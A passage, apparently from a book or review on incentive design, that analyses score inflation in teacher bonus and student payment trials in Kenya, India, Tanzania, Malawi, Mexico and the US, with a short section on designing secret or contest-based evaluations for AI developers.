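1. The authority groups each pupil with pupils elsewhere who began the year at the same level, in similar classrooms.
2. All of them take the same new test at the end of the year.
3. Each pupil gets a percentile rank within the group.
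4. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of the pupils' percentiles.

A pupil at the 70th percentile has outscored 70% of similar pupils, so the teacher has in effect won 70% of a large number of contests. Because each contest is between pupils who started at the same level, the teacher cannot ignore any group as hopelessly behind or already safe.

The authority still has to set the size of the prize. For a contest between two teachers, Barlevy and Neal set it at R/h(0), where R is the value to society of one more unit of learning and h(0) is how much that unit raises a teacher's chance of winning when both teachers work equally hard. If a unit is worth 10 and raises the chance by 8 percentage points, the prize should be 125. The teacher then expects to gain 10 from the extra unit, the same as its value to society.

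The contest works only if luck plays a large enough part in who wins. Suppose each teacher has one pupil and the cost of effort is again d²/2. The best effort for society is then 10 units, which costs the teacher 50. With a prize of 125 and an even chance of winning, the teacher expects 62.5, which is more than the cost, and makes the effort. If luck played a smaller part, so that a unit of teaching raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the formula would give a prize of only 50. An even chance of winning that is worth 25, which is less than the cost, so the teacher would be better off making no effort. Barlevy and Neal proved that if luck matters enough, the best effort for society is an equilibrium, meaning that no teacher gains by departing from it.

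Paying for rank reduces coaching only because it allows the test to be changed completely. If the test stayed predictable and θ + μ remained above 1, teachers would still coach to beat each other. The scheme does nothing to prevent cheating, the exclusion of weak pupils or the neglect of untested skills.

Contests between teachers also have practical problems. Teachers who know privately that they are better or worse than their rivals put in less effort than would be best for society. Contests within one school could discourage teachers from helping each other, and small groups of rivals could agree to limit their effort. Barlevy and Neal therefore prefer large, anonymous groups drawn from many schools.

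Ranks also cannot show whether pupils as a whole are improving, because somebody is always at the 70th percentile. Barlevy and Neal recommend a separate test for that, with no rewards attached and taken only by random samples of schools. This audit measure can keep the same format for years because nobody has a reason to coach for it. Researchers have since tried pay for percentile with real teachers. A study in Tanzania compared it with threshold pay, and *Pay by Design* compared it with simpler schemes in western China.

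Bornstein and colleagues propose a contest that keeps the threshold. A regulator would bar any AI model that fell below a safety standard, pair the remaining models at random and give the developer of the safer one in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit. In one version of their mathematical model, a developer who needs to spend 0.5 to meet the standard and values the extra reward at 0.25 would spend about 0.59. Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a threshold alone, but they calculated these figures from assumed company valuations.

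The model also assumes that more spending always increases compliance, and that the developer's and the regulator's test data come from the same distribution. If developers could instead spend the money on gaming the regulator's test, competition would give them a reason to game it more, just as it would for teachers with a predictable exam.

### Random private tasks

AI tests can also keep their content secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who wants broadly capable models but knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's reward depends only on those tasks, so work on anything else raises the reward only if it also improves performance on them.

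Truong and colleagues proved that no such set can guarantee the best result for society. They take a model that the reward does not favour and add an untested task at which it excels. Society would then prefer this model, but the developer still has no reason to build it. The proof shows only that this can happen, and a published benchmark may still do well if training for its tasks also improves performance on untested ones.

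Their alternative is for the evaluator to keep its tasks private, draw one at random and reward the developer for performance on it. The developer then trains for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to come up. It may train for tasks the evaluator doesn't have.

Suppose coding, law and medicine matter equally. A developer has 100 units of effort, and its score on each subject is 10 times the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator has tasks for coding and law but none for medicine.

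| What the developer knows or believes | Coding | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published tasks are coding and law | 71 | 71 | 0 | 47 |
| One private task: 40% coding, 40% law, 20% medicine | 67 | 67 | 33 | 56 |
| One private task: equal chances | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

When the tasks become private, the coding and law scores fall but the average across all three subjects rises, because the developer wrongly believes that medicine might be on the test. A developer who correctly guessed that medicine was not on the test would behave as if the tasks were public.

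Truong and colleagues proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best for society:

shortfall ≤ 4B × TV

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs into society's true weights. In the second row of the table, 13% would have to move from coding and law to medicine, so TV is 0.13. With B at 100, the limit on the shortfall is 53 points, far above the actual shortfall of about 2. Once TV is above 0.25, the limit is uninformative because no shortfall can be larger than B. The limit is useful because it shows that a developer whose beliefs match society's needs will make the best choice.

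Truong and colleagues reward the score itself. Adding a high threshold can undo the benefit of secret tasks by narrowing training. If the developer earns a prize only for scoring at least 70 on the task drawn, it needs to put 49 units of effort into a subject to have any chance there. It has enough for two subjects but not three. Even if it thinks all three are equally likely, it does best to reach 70 in two and neglect the third, which gives it a two-thirds chance of the prize. Spreading its effort evenly would give it 58 in every subject, which is too low to win the prize but would be enough to pass in all three if the threshold were 55.

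A contest can keep its test items secret and still reveal what kind of task they are. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 contest cannot see its private puzzles, but they know that the test will consist of picture puzzles, so they have no reason to prepare for anything else.

### What repeated tests reveal

A score from a single random task is very noisy. Averaging over n tasks divides the variance by about n, but the developer then sees n of the evaluator's tasks in each round of testing. Over time the developer learns which kinds of task come up and can stop preparing for the rest.

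Truong and colleagues model a developer who starts with beliefs that match society's weights and updates them after each round. If there are N possible tasks and each round shows n of them, the distance between the developer's beliefs and society's weights after t rounds is at most nt/(nt + N). With 400 possible tasks and 10 shown per round, the limit is 20% after 10 rounds and 50% after 40. With one task per round, it is 9% after 40 rounds. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that results must get worse. If the evaluator's tasks were a fair sample of what society needs, learning about them would do no harm.

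In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning questions, the evaluator knew of only four of the eight underlying skills. The shortfall grew each round, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator also kept finding and filling gaps in its tests, for instance by following up on users' complaints, the shortfall rose at first and then fell. Replacing old items with new ones of the same kind would not have this effect, because the developer would still know which skills to ignore.

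The faster the evaluator fills gaps, the more it can reveal. Truong and colleagues give a rule of thumb for n, the number of tasks per round, that gives equal weight to score variance and the shortfall. With 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% per round and task scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best n is 3 or 4. Real evaluators may correct much more slowly. HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work.

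The developer in this model always truly improves on the tasks it trains for. It cannot memorise items, exploit a format or produce a false result, so it can go wrong only by training for too few kinds of task. The model also puts no penalty on effort, so the reward changes what the developer works on but not how hard it works. Random private tasks may well make memorisation harder in practice, but Truong and colleagues' results do not show how much of a score gain would be real if developers could game the tasks as well as train for them.

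## Randomised trials that paid teachers for test scores

Researchers can find out how much of a score gain is real by offering teachers a bonus in randomly chosen schools, then testing pupils in schools with and without the bonus on both the rewarded exam and an audit measure. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance probably comes from the bonus. The most informative trials took place in Kenya, India and Tanzania, where teachers were often absent and many pupils learned little.

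These trials report gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile.

### Kenya: prizes for a school's exam results

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in two rural districts of western Kenya. In February 1998, a Dutch charity called International Child Support offered 50 of them the chance to win prizes for teachers of grades 4 to 8. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), an earlier version of the study, reports that the offer went to every second school on a list sorted by location, past aid and name. This wasn't strictly a lottery, but the two groups had similar exam scores, exam attendance and teacher absence beforehand.

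Each teacher at a winning school received a prize, ranging from bed linen worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21% to 43% of a month's salary. Half of the prizes went to the schools with the highest scores and half to those that had improved most, and 24 of the 50 schools won a prize. The cutoff was a rank among schools, so teachers could not know in advance what score would be enough.

The charity ranked schools by their average score on the district's government exams, counting every pupil enrolled when the programme began. Pupils who missed a multiple-choice exam got 15 points out of 100, less than the 25 they could expect from guessing, and those who missed the English essay got zero. This rule gave schools a reason to keep weak pupils enrolled and bring them to the exam. The exam cost families about $2, and about a fifth of pupils didn't take it before the programme.

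The prizes ran for two years. The charity also gave its own free exam as the audit measure. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the prize schools did than the others.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3, after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Government exam, pupils who took it | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Charity's own exam | 0.05 | −0.02 | Only 27 schools took part |

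About two-thirds of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to take the exam. Exam attendance rose by 7 percentage points. The extra exam-takers scored 38 on average, whereas if absent they would have been assigned a penalty score averaging about 13, a gain of 25 points each. Spread over all pupils, that added 1.8 points to the school average, or 0.14 standard deviations. Higher scores among the pupils who took the exam added another 0.08 standard deviations. The dropout rate didn't fall, so the extra exam-takers were pupils who would have been in school anyway.

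Among pupils who took the government exam, scores rose by 0.14, but the charity's exam showed no gain. In the first year, both exams were multiple-choice, and the estimated effects were almost the same and small enough to be due to chance. The gap appeared in the second year, when the charity switched to mostly fill-in-the-blank questions. By then, teachers had also seen the first prize ceremony and understood the rules better, so the change in format may not fully explain the gap.

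Some evidence points to coaching. In extra preparation sessions, teachers told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. The harder part of the charity's second-year English exam had 4 multiple-choice questions and 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. Pupils in prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better on the multiple-choice questions, though four questions is a small sample. They did 2.2 points better on the fill-in-the-blank questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The 2003 version also reports that the largest gains came in the combined geography, history and Christian religion exam, which depends heavily on memorisation.

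A different audit measure would have led to a different conclusion. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2008) reports results from the national exam at the end of primary school. This exam did not count towards the prizes, but the government exams that did were practice versions of it. In the second year, pupils in prize schools scored 0.17 higher on the national exam, although this estimate is imprecise. The national exam has the same format as the rewarded exams, so a gain on it could come from learning or from test-taking skills.

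The results from the charity's exam are also inconclusive. The second-year estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.11, and Glewwe and colleagues note that the difference between the effects on the two exams could be due to chance.

Their case that the gains were narrow therefore also depends on what teachers did. On unannounced visits, researchers found teachers absent about 20% of the time in the comparison schools, and the prizes did not change that rate. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed in prize schools said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no increase. But in the second year, headmasters of prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report holding extra preparation sessions in any given term or holiday. A typical school that held them spent about 5 hours a week on them in term and 25 in the holidays.

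There was little sign of widespread cheating, although in the first year the charity disqualified one prize school for colluding with the exam's outside supervisors.

When the prizes ended, exam attendance returned to the level in the other schools, and the gain on the prize formula disappeared. The 2003 version concluded that pupils had not kept their gains. The published version is more cautious because many pupils had left the sample by then. Its results are consistent with pupils keeping all of their gains, keeping none, or forgetting at the usual rate.

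### India: a test written to detect shallow preparation

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. From 2005, one hundred schools paid each teacher a bonus based on the progress of their own pupils. Another hundred paid all their teachers the same bonus, based on the progress of the whole school, and the last hundred paid none.

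The first-year bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point by which the average gain in mathematics and language exceeded 5 points. A gain of 8 points earned 1,500 rupees, at a time when teachers earned about 8,000 a month. The 5-point threshold allowed for what pupils forget over the summer before the first test, and the programme dropped it in the second year. Pay rose gradually from the threshold, so a gain of 5.1 points earned only 50 rupees and teachers had little reason to aim for exactly 5. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no gap in the results just below the threshold.

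Scores rose by 0.15 in the first year and by a total of 0.22 over two years. The two-year gain was 0.27 in mathematics and 0.17 in language. It was 0.28 in schools with individual bonuses and 0.15 in those with group bonuses.

A professional testing company wrote the tests. About 70% of the questions were "mechanical", meaning they followed the format of textbook exercises. The rest were "conceptual" and tested the same skills in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in bonus schools did significantly better on both types, and the two gains did not differ significantly. The gains also did not depend much on repeated questions. In the second year, pupils in bonus schools did 4.3 percentage points better on questions that had appeared in an earlier test and 3.9 points better on new ones.

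The result was similar overall for multiple-choice questions, with a second-year gain of 4.2 points compared with 3.7 on other questions. But in language alone, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7 points, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. This suggests some coaching, though pupils clearly improved on both kinds of question.

All these questions were part of the rewarded tests. The results show that preparation went beyond memorising old questions, but there was no separate, unrewarded test of mathematics or language. The unrewarded tests covered science and social studies. After two years, pupils in bonus schools scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the gains in mathematics and language accounted for nearly all of these differences. Pupils may have understood science better because they could read better, which would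 be a real benefit. Glewwe and colleagues point out that some of the questions were multiple-choice, so test-taking skills could also have helped.

As in Kenya, the bonus did not bring more teachers to school. Teachers were absent 25% of the time in bonus schools and 23% in the others. Their accounts of their own work differed much more:

| Teachers who reported | Bonus schools | Schools without a bonus |
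|---|---|---|
| Special preparation for the tests | 64% | 32% |
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
| Classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |

The Kenyan homework claims are a reason to doubt such reports. But in India, interviewers asked teachers in both groups of schools the same open-ended questions, and pupils whose teachers reported holding classes outside school hours made larger gains. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that classroom observers missed these changes because they didn't see after-school classes and mostly visited before the busiest period of test preparation.

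Another hundred schools received an extra teacher, and a further hundred money for materials. Their scores rose by only 0.09 over the two years, although the extra teachers and materials cost more than the bonuses. The bonuses therefore raised scores more for less money, but some of that advantage could be score inflation, because teachers in the other schools had no financial reason to prepare pupils for that particular test. The published results end while teachers were still earning bonuses, so they don't show whether the gains lasted.

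### Why the results differed

The Kenyan prizes and the Indian group bonuses raised scores on the rewarded exams by almost the same amount, 0.14 and 0.15. In both countries, teachers did more exam preparation but did not come to school more often. The trials differ mainly in how much pupils' gains carried over to other questions.

The design of the tests is one likely reason. Kenya's government exams followed a predictable multiple-choice format, so teachers could raise scores by going over old papers and teaching pupils to guess. In India, most questions were not multiple-choice, few were repeats and nearly a third were deliberately unfamiliar, so teachers had more reason to teach the subject itself. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also argue that ordinary good teaching in India may already be close to exam preparation, so pupils lose little when teachers shift to the latter.

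The bonus formulas also differed. In Kenya, getting one more pupil to sit the exam added about 25 points to the total used to calculate the school's average, without any teaching. The Indian formula also penalised absence, but about the same proportion of pupils missed the tests with and without a bonus. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that modest rewards for a whole school may lead teachers to do whatever raises the score with the least effort, while stronger individual rewards may lead them to do more. The larger gains from individual bonuses in India fit that idea, but they show only that scores rose more, and no trial varied the test and the formula separately.

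Low starting effort can't explain the difference, because both countries had it. A quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on a typical day, and fewer than half were teaching. Low effort may help explain why bonuses worked at all. In Muralidharan and Sundararaman's version of the multitask model, teachers feel bad if they do less than a customary amount of work. A bonus can add effort when that amount is small, but is more likely to shift effort from one kind of teaching to another when it is large.

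This could be why two American trials found no effect on what pupils learned. Goodman and Turner (2010) studied school bonuses in New York City, and Springer and colleagues (2010) studied a bonus scheme in Nashville, Tennessee. But the teachers may also have found the bonuses too small, or not known how to earn them. Because neither trial found a gain, they also can't show how much of a gain would have been real.

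### Tanzania: thresholds against pay for percentile

*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) reports the closest test of the threshold itself. In 2015 and 2016, Twaweza, a civil society organisation, paid teachers of grades 1 to 3 in Tanzania for results in basic reading and arithmetic. The trial covered 180 schools in ten districts. Sixty schools had threshold bonuses, sixty had pay for percentile (the contest between similar pupils that Barlevy and Neal devised), and sixty had no bonuses. Both schemes had a budget of about $3 per pupil, and the average bonus was 3.5% of a year's salary after tax.

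The threshold scheme set a fixed pass mark for each of several skills. In first-grade mathematics these were counting, recognising numbers, comparing them, addition and subtraction. Teachers earned money for each pupil who passed a skill. Twaweza set a budget for each skill and divided it by the number of pupils who passed. If the budget for addition was $1,000, each pass earned $4 if 250 pupils passed and $2 if 500 did. Harder skills therefore paid more per pass, because fewer pupils passed them. In the first year, a pass in first-grade counting was worth $0.24 and one in third-grade multiplication $1.74.

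Under pay for percentile, teachers earned $1.77 in each subject for a pupil in the top 1% of a group with similar earlier scores, and $0.89 for one in the middle. Mbiti and colleagues carefully explained both schemes, partly because earlier researchers, including Goodman and Turner, had raised concerns that teachers misunderstood their bonuses. Later quizzes showed that most teachers understood the main rules.

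Pupils took two tests with very similar questions, a few weeks apart, at the end of each year. All pupils in grades 1 to 3 were due to take the rewarded test, including those in schools without bonuses. A random sample of ten pupils per grade in each school took the unrewarded one. The table shows the combined results for mathematics and Kiswahili, the language of instruction, compared with results in the schools that paid nothing.

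| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, rewarded test | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Thresholds, unrewarded test | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Pay for percentile, rewarded test | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Pay for percentile, unrewarded test | −0.03 | 0.04 |

In the second year, paying teachers by thresholds raised scores on the rewarded test 2.3 times as much as on the unrewarded test, less than the three to six times that Koretz reported for American tests. Under pay for percentile, the gain on the unrewarded test was about a third of the gain on the rewarded test, and could be due to chance.

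Mbiti and colleagues think the difference between the two tests comes from how hard pupils tried. Teachers who could earn a bonus had a reason to make pupils take the rewarded test seriously, but not the other one. They cite similar evidence from a trial by Behrman and colleagues (2015) in Mexico, which compared rewards for teachers with rewards for students. If Mbiti and colleagues are right, the unrewarded test understates what pupils had learned.

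It could also overstate learning, because both tests used the same kinds of question. The trial had no test in an unfamiliar format, such as Kenya's fill-in-the-blank exam, to check for coaching.

Cheating is a less likely explanation. Twaweza randomly gave each pupil one of ten versions of the rewarded test to prevent copying, and its own staff handled and marked the papers. It also checked pupils against a list of names and photographs taken at the start.

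Attendance matters more, because in the second year the share of pupils who took the rewarded test was 5 percentage points higher in threshold schools than in schools without a bonus. Mbiti and colleagues calculated that the effect on mathematics in threshold schools could be as low as −0.02 if the extra pupils were all among the strongest, or as high as 0.32 if they were all among the weakest.

### Which scheme did better, and for whom

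Mbiti and colleagues' model predicted that pay for percentile would produce more teaching and learning than thresholds. In the second year, scores were higher under thresholds by 0.10 on the rewarded test and 0.05 on the unrewarded one. Neither difference is conclusive, but there is no sign that pay for percentile was better. Thresholds were also cheaper to run, because each pupil needed only one test a year and nobody had to match the result to earlier scores.

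Thresholds may have worked well because they gave teachers clear goals tied to the curriculum. Teachers competing against unknown colleagues across the country also expected bonuses about 18% smaller than teachers in threshold schools expected. Any unfairness in the first-grade contests probably doesn't explain the findings, which were much the same for grades 2 and 3 alone. First-grade pupils had no earlier scores, so Twaweza had to group them by their school's past results.

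*Pay by Design* found that pay for percentile did better in China than other formulas that also paid teachers by rank. This doesn't show that paying by rank works better than paying for reaching a threshold, so it doesn't conflict with the Tanzanian result.

Mbiti and colleagues divided pupils into five groups by starting score to see whether teachers had favoured those near a pass mark. In the first year, the strongest pupils tended to gain most on the unrewarded test, especially under pay for percentile. By the second year, gains didn't differ significantly between the groups under either scheme. Scores didn't cluster around the pass marks, since most pupils were well above or below them. Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) studied a later, cheaper phase of the programme in *Designing Testing Scalable Teacher Incentive Programme Tanzania* and again found no systematic difference by starting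 score.

Twaweza had set many thresholds, from very easy to fairly hard, so that most pupils would be within reach of one. The results are good evidence that several thresholds need not leave weak pupils behind, but they don't show that a single high threshold would be harmless. The trial also had no schools where teachers were paid for each point gained, so it can't separate the effect of a jump in pay at the pass mark from the effects of clearer goals and larger expected bonuses.

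There is no evidence that other subjects suffered. Science carried no bonus, and second-year science scores were about 0.08 higher under both schemes, a difference that could be chance. The share of pupils repeating a grade was 3.3 percentage points lower in threshold schools than in schools without a bonus, where it was 14%. School committees used their own records to decide who repeated, but the repetition rate may not be fully independent evidence of learning, because most schools also used the rewarded test as their official end-of-year exam.

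Mbiti and colleagues tested for lasting effects among pupils who moved up to fourth grade after one year of the programme. A year later, pupils from threshold schools were 0.05 ahead and those from pay-for-percentile schools were level with the others. They take this as a sign that the gains faded, but this comparison could hardly have detected fading, because the first-year gain from thresholds on the unrewarded test was only 0.06.

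The table compares the second-year results from the three countries, in standard deviations.

| Programme | Reward rule | Rewarded gain | Audit gain | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Prizes for the schools that ranked highest or improved most | 0.14 among exam-takers; 0.22 on the prize formula | −0.02 on the charity's exam; 0.17 on the national exam | Formula gain disappeared; exam gain uncertain |
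| India | Payment for each point of average gain, above 5 points in the first year | 0.22 | 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies; no audit test in the rewarded subjects | Not measured; bonuses were still running |
| Tanzania, thresholds | Payment for each pupil who passed each skill | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 in fourth grade, which could be chance |
| Tanzania, pay for percentile | Payment for each pupil's rank among similar pupils | 0.13 | 0.04, which could be chance | None found in fourth grade |

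## Trials of payments to students and families

Teacher bonuses depend on pupils' scores, but many governments pay poor families to send their children to school, which is easier to check. Under a conditional cash transfer, a family receives regular payments as long as a child attends, and some programmes also require visits to a health clinic. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) cites a World Bank count of more than 29 countries with such programmes.

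Governments pay families to send children to school because they want the children to learn and later earn more, but a school register only records attendance. A family can honestly meet the attendance condition even if the child learns nothing. The payment may also have no effect, because the child might have gone to school anyway.

### Progresa in Mexico

Mexico's Progresa began in 1997, and its careful evaluation encouraged other countries to copy it. The evaluation covered 506 communities, some of them randomly selected to join earlier than others. Baird and colleagues report figures from Behrman, Sengupta and Todd (2005) for 15-year-olds who were in school when the programme began. In the programme communities, 31.3% of them dropped out, 6.4 percentage points fewer than would have without the programme. About 62% would therefore have stayed in school without it. This means roughly nine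 in ten families whose 15-year-old stayed received money for something they would have done anyway.

The extra schooling produced no detectable gains on learning tests. Behrman, Parker and Todd (2009) found no effect on mathematics or language scores in Mexico. Filmer and Schady (2009) found no effect on test scores in Cambodia, although a similar programme there had raised enrolment by about 25 percentage points.

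Adult outcomes look better. Araujo and Macours (2021), in *Education, Income and Mobility*, followed up children from the original communities after about twenty years, when those who had been of school age were in their early thirties. People with more exposure to Progresa had more schooling and higher earnings, had moved more, including abroad, and had started families later. The paper also reports more schooling among those who had been very young when the programme began. Parker and Vogl point out that this survey reached 94% of the school-age group, whereas studies using the programme's own data had lost at least a quarter within ten years.

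Parker and Vogl instead compared people using the timing of the programme and how widely it had spread in each part of the country. In an early draft, they estimate a gain of roughly 1.5 years of schooling for both sexes. Women's earnings rose by an amount equal to half the average among people too old to have benefited. The comparison was not randomised, but its results, like the survey's, indicate that the programme had lasting effects on schooling and income.

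These results can be consistent with flat test scores. A school certificate may help someone get a job even if the extra years taught little, and the tests may have missed useful skills. The money itself may also have helped. Some Mexican households mistakenly thought the cash had no conditions, and de Brauw and Hoddinott (2010) found lower enrolment among them, but those households may have differed in other ways. To separate the effect of the condition from that of the money, researchers needed to give some families the same cash with no condition.

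### Malawi: the same cash with and without a condition

Baird and colleagues compared conditional and unconditional payments in 2008 and 2009 in Zomba, a district in southern Malawi. They followed 2,284 girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were in school and had never married. They randomly assigned 46 areas to conditional payments, 27 to unconditional payments and 88 to none. The average payment was $10 a month, nearly a tenth of average household spending, and was shared between the girl and her parents.

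In the conditional areas, a girl who attended less than 80% of school days in a month lost the next month's payment, and payments resumed when her attendance recovered. Families in the unconditional areas only had to collect the money. The table compares each group with girls in areas without payments and gives test results in standard deviations.

| Effect after two years | Conditional cash | Unconditional cash |
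|---|---|---|
| Extra terms enrolled, out of six, according to the girls | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Enrolment gain according to teachers, with conditional cash set at 100 | 100 | 43 |
| English reading test | 0.14 | No detectable gain |
| Reasoning test | 0.17 | 0.14, which could be chance |
| Ever married | 1.2 points lower, which could be chance | 7.9 points lower |
| Ever pregnant | No detectable change | 6.7 points lower |

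The girls' own answers would have led to the wrong conclusion about enrolment. In areas without payments, 17% of the girls who said they were enrolled in one term of 2009 had never attended that term, according to school registers. Girls who received unconditional cash overstated their enrolment just as often, but those who received conditional cash did so about half as often, probably because they knew the programme checked. Teachers' reports were more accurate and did not overstate enrolment more in one group than in another. According to these reports, money alone produced 43% of the enrolment gain, and the condition produced the rest.

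With the condition, the lowest payment offered, $5 a month, produced the whole enrolment gain, and larger payments added nothing. Without the condition, the same gain required paying parents more than $10 a month.

The English, mathematics and reasoning tests, given at the girls' homes, were audit measures, so the modest gain in English suggests real learning. That gain was also larger than the gain from unconditional cash. If the two schemes worked equally well, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

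The conditional scheme stopped paying girls when they left school, which withheld help from those most at risk of early marriage. Hardly any girls still in school were married. Among those who had left, about half were married in both the conditional areas and the areas without payments, while the rate in the unconditional areas was about half as high. Girls in the unconditional areas still received money after leaving school, which may have eased the pressure to marry early. This comparison is less secure than the one for all girls, because those who leave school are not a random group. The conditional scheme did not make early marriage more common than having no programme.

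### After the payments stopped

In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) returned to the same young women more than two years after the last payment. Among those who had been in school at the start, neither scheme had a detectable lasting effect on years of schooling or on practical skills, such as working out change in a market. One reason may be that 88% of those who received nothing had finished primary school anyway. Some of the women had dropped out of the study by then, so the results cannot rule out sizeable lasting gains in education.

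Unconditional cash reduced marriage and pregnancy among young women only while the payments lasted. Both rose sharply as soon as the payments stopped, and by 2012 the recipients were as likely to have married or been pregnant as those who had received nothing.

The trial also offered conditional cash to girls who had already left school when it began, and many went back. In 2012 they had 0.6 more years of schooling than similar girls without payments, were 10.7 percentage points less likely to have married, and had 0.15 fewer children on average. But they did not earn more. In this sample, that much extra schooling would predict a gain of 0.13 standard deviations in practical skills. The estimated gain was 0.06, too imprecise to distinguish from either 0.13 or zero.

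For other countries, Baird and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Molina-Millán and colleagues, which found fairly consistent long-term gains in schooling but mixed results for skills, employment and earnings. Ten years later, boys who had joined a programme in Nicaragua between the ages of 9 and 12 had more schooling and had learned substantially more. Girls there gained no extra schooling, but they earned more and had fewer children. Attendance could therefore overstate or understate the benefits that governments wanted.

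### A scholarship for Kenyan girls

Payments can also depend directly on results. The charity that ran the Kenyan teacher prizes later offered scholarships to sixth-grade girls in the neighbouring districts of Busia and Teso. *Incentives to Learn* (Kremer, Miguel and Thornton, 2009) compared 64 schools randomly chosen for the programme with 63 others. As with the teacher prizes, the cutoff was a rank rather than a fixed score. In each district, the girls in programme schools who scored in the top 15% on the year's exams won $19.20 a year for two years, part of it paid to the school and part to the family, and received public recognition at a school assembly.

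Girls' exam scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations overall, and by 0.27 in Busia. The results for Teso are unclear. After lightning killed seven pupils at a school there, some people blamed the charity and several schools left the trial. Depending on how the missing pupils would have scored, the effect in Teso could be anything from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.23.

If only the girls themselves responded to the reward, those with little chance of winning should have gained little. The table groups the girls from the first year by their score before the programme.

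| Starting score | Chance of winning | Gain, both districts | Gain, Busia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 55% | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Second quarter | 13% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Third quarter | 5% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Lowest quarter | 3% | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The gains in the lower two quarters are too imprecise to be certain on their own, but there is no sign that the scholarship helped only likely winners. Boys in Busia could not win it, yet their scores rose by about 0.15 in the schools that stayed in the trial and had earlier exam results.

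Better teacher attendance may explain part of this. Attendance rose by 4.8 percentage points across both districts and by 7 points in Busia, where absence fell by about half. One Busia teacher said parents had begun asking teachers to work hard so that their daughters could win. Using an estimate from India of how much teacher attendance matters, Kremer and colleagues calculated that better attendance could account for almost all of the boys' gain in Busia and a little less than half of the girls'. Paying teachers directly had not raised their attendance in the same region, and nobody has a firm explanation for the difference.

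The gains also lasted for at least a year. Busia girls from the first competition were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead in the following year's exams, when they could no longer win anything, and 0.19 ahead on a separate exam in February 2003. The later gain remained even with the scholarship winners left out. Pupils in programme schools were no more likely to attend extra coaching, and the exam monitors recorded no cheating.

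This is good evidence against a brief burst of effort on exam day as the explanation, but weaker evidence against coaching, because the later exams resembled the rewarded ones. Teachers also still had a reason to work harder in 2002, because the next year's girls were competing in the same schools.

### Paying for books, grades and scores in American cities

The economist Roland Fryer tested whether it is better to pay pupils for activities that should help them learn (inputs) or for results. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports trials in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago, with about 27,000 pupils across the paid and unpaid groups.

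Dallas paid second graders $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester. To prove they had read a book, pupils had to score at least 80% on their only attempt at a computer quiz. New York paid for scores on ten tests, with a fixed amount for each extra point. Chicago paid ninth graders $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in each of five courses. Pupils who failed one course lost the money for all five until they made up the failure. The programme held back half of the pay until graduation.

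The last two columns show effects on separate tests that carried no payment, in standard deviations. None can be distinguished from zero.

| City and grade | Paid for | Average earned | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, grade 2 | Books read | $14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| New York, grade 4 | Test scores | $139 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| New York, grade 7 | Test scores | $232 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
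| Chicago, grade 9 | Course grades | $696 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

In New York, even the rewarded scores did not rise, so there was no score inflation to detect. On the final rewarded mathematics test, seventh graders in schools with payments scored 0.12 lower than those in schools without them. In Chicago, grades rose by 0.09 and pupils passed about half a course more, though both results are only marginally significant. The gain did not appear on the unrewarded test, but that test had little to do with everyday lessons and took place about four months after the payments ended, so it cannot show whether pupils had learned more or had found easier ways to get good grades.

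The average for Dallas combines two groups with different results. Pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.17. Those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.12 lower, although that could be due to chance. The bilingual pupils read about 15 books each, 6 of them in English, and Fryer suggests that reading in English may have taken time from learning to read Spanish. If so, the payment encouraged real reading but harmed a skill it did not reward. A trial that paid for books in Spanish could test this explanation.

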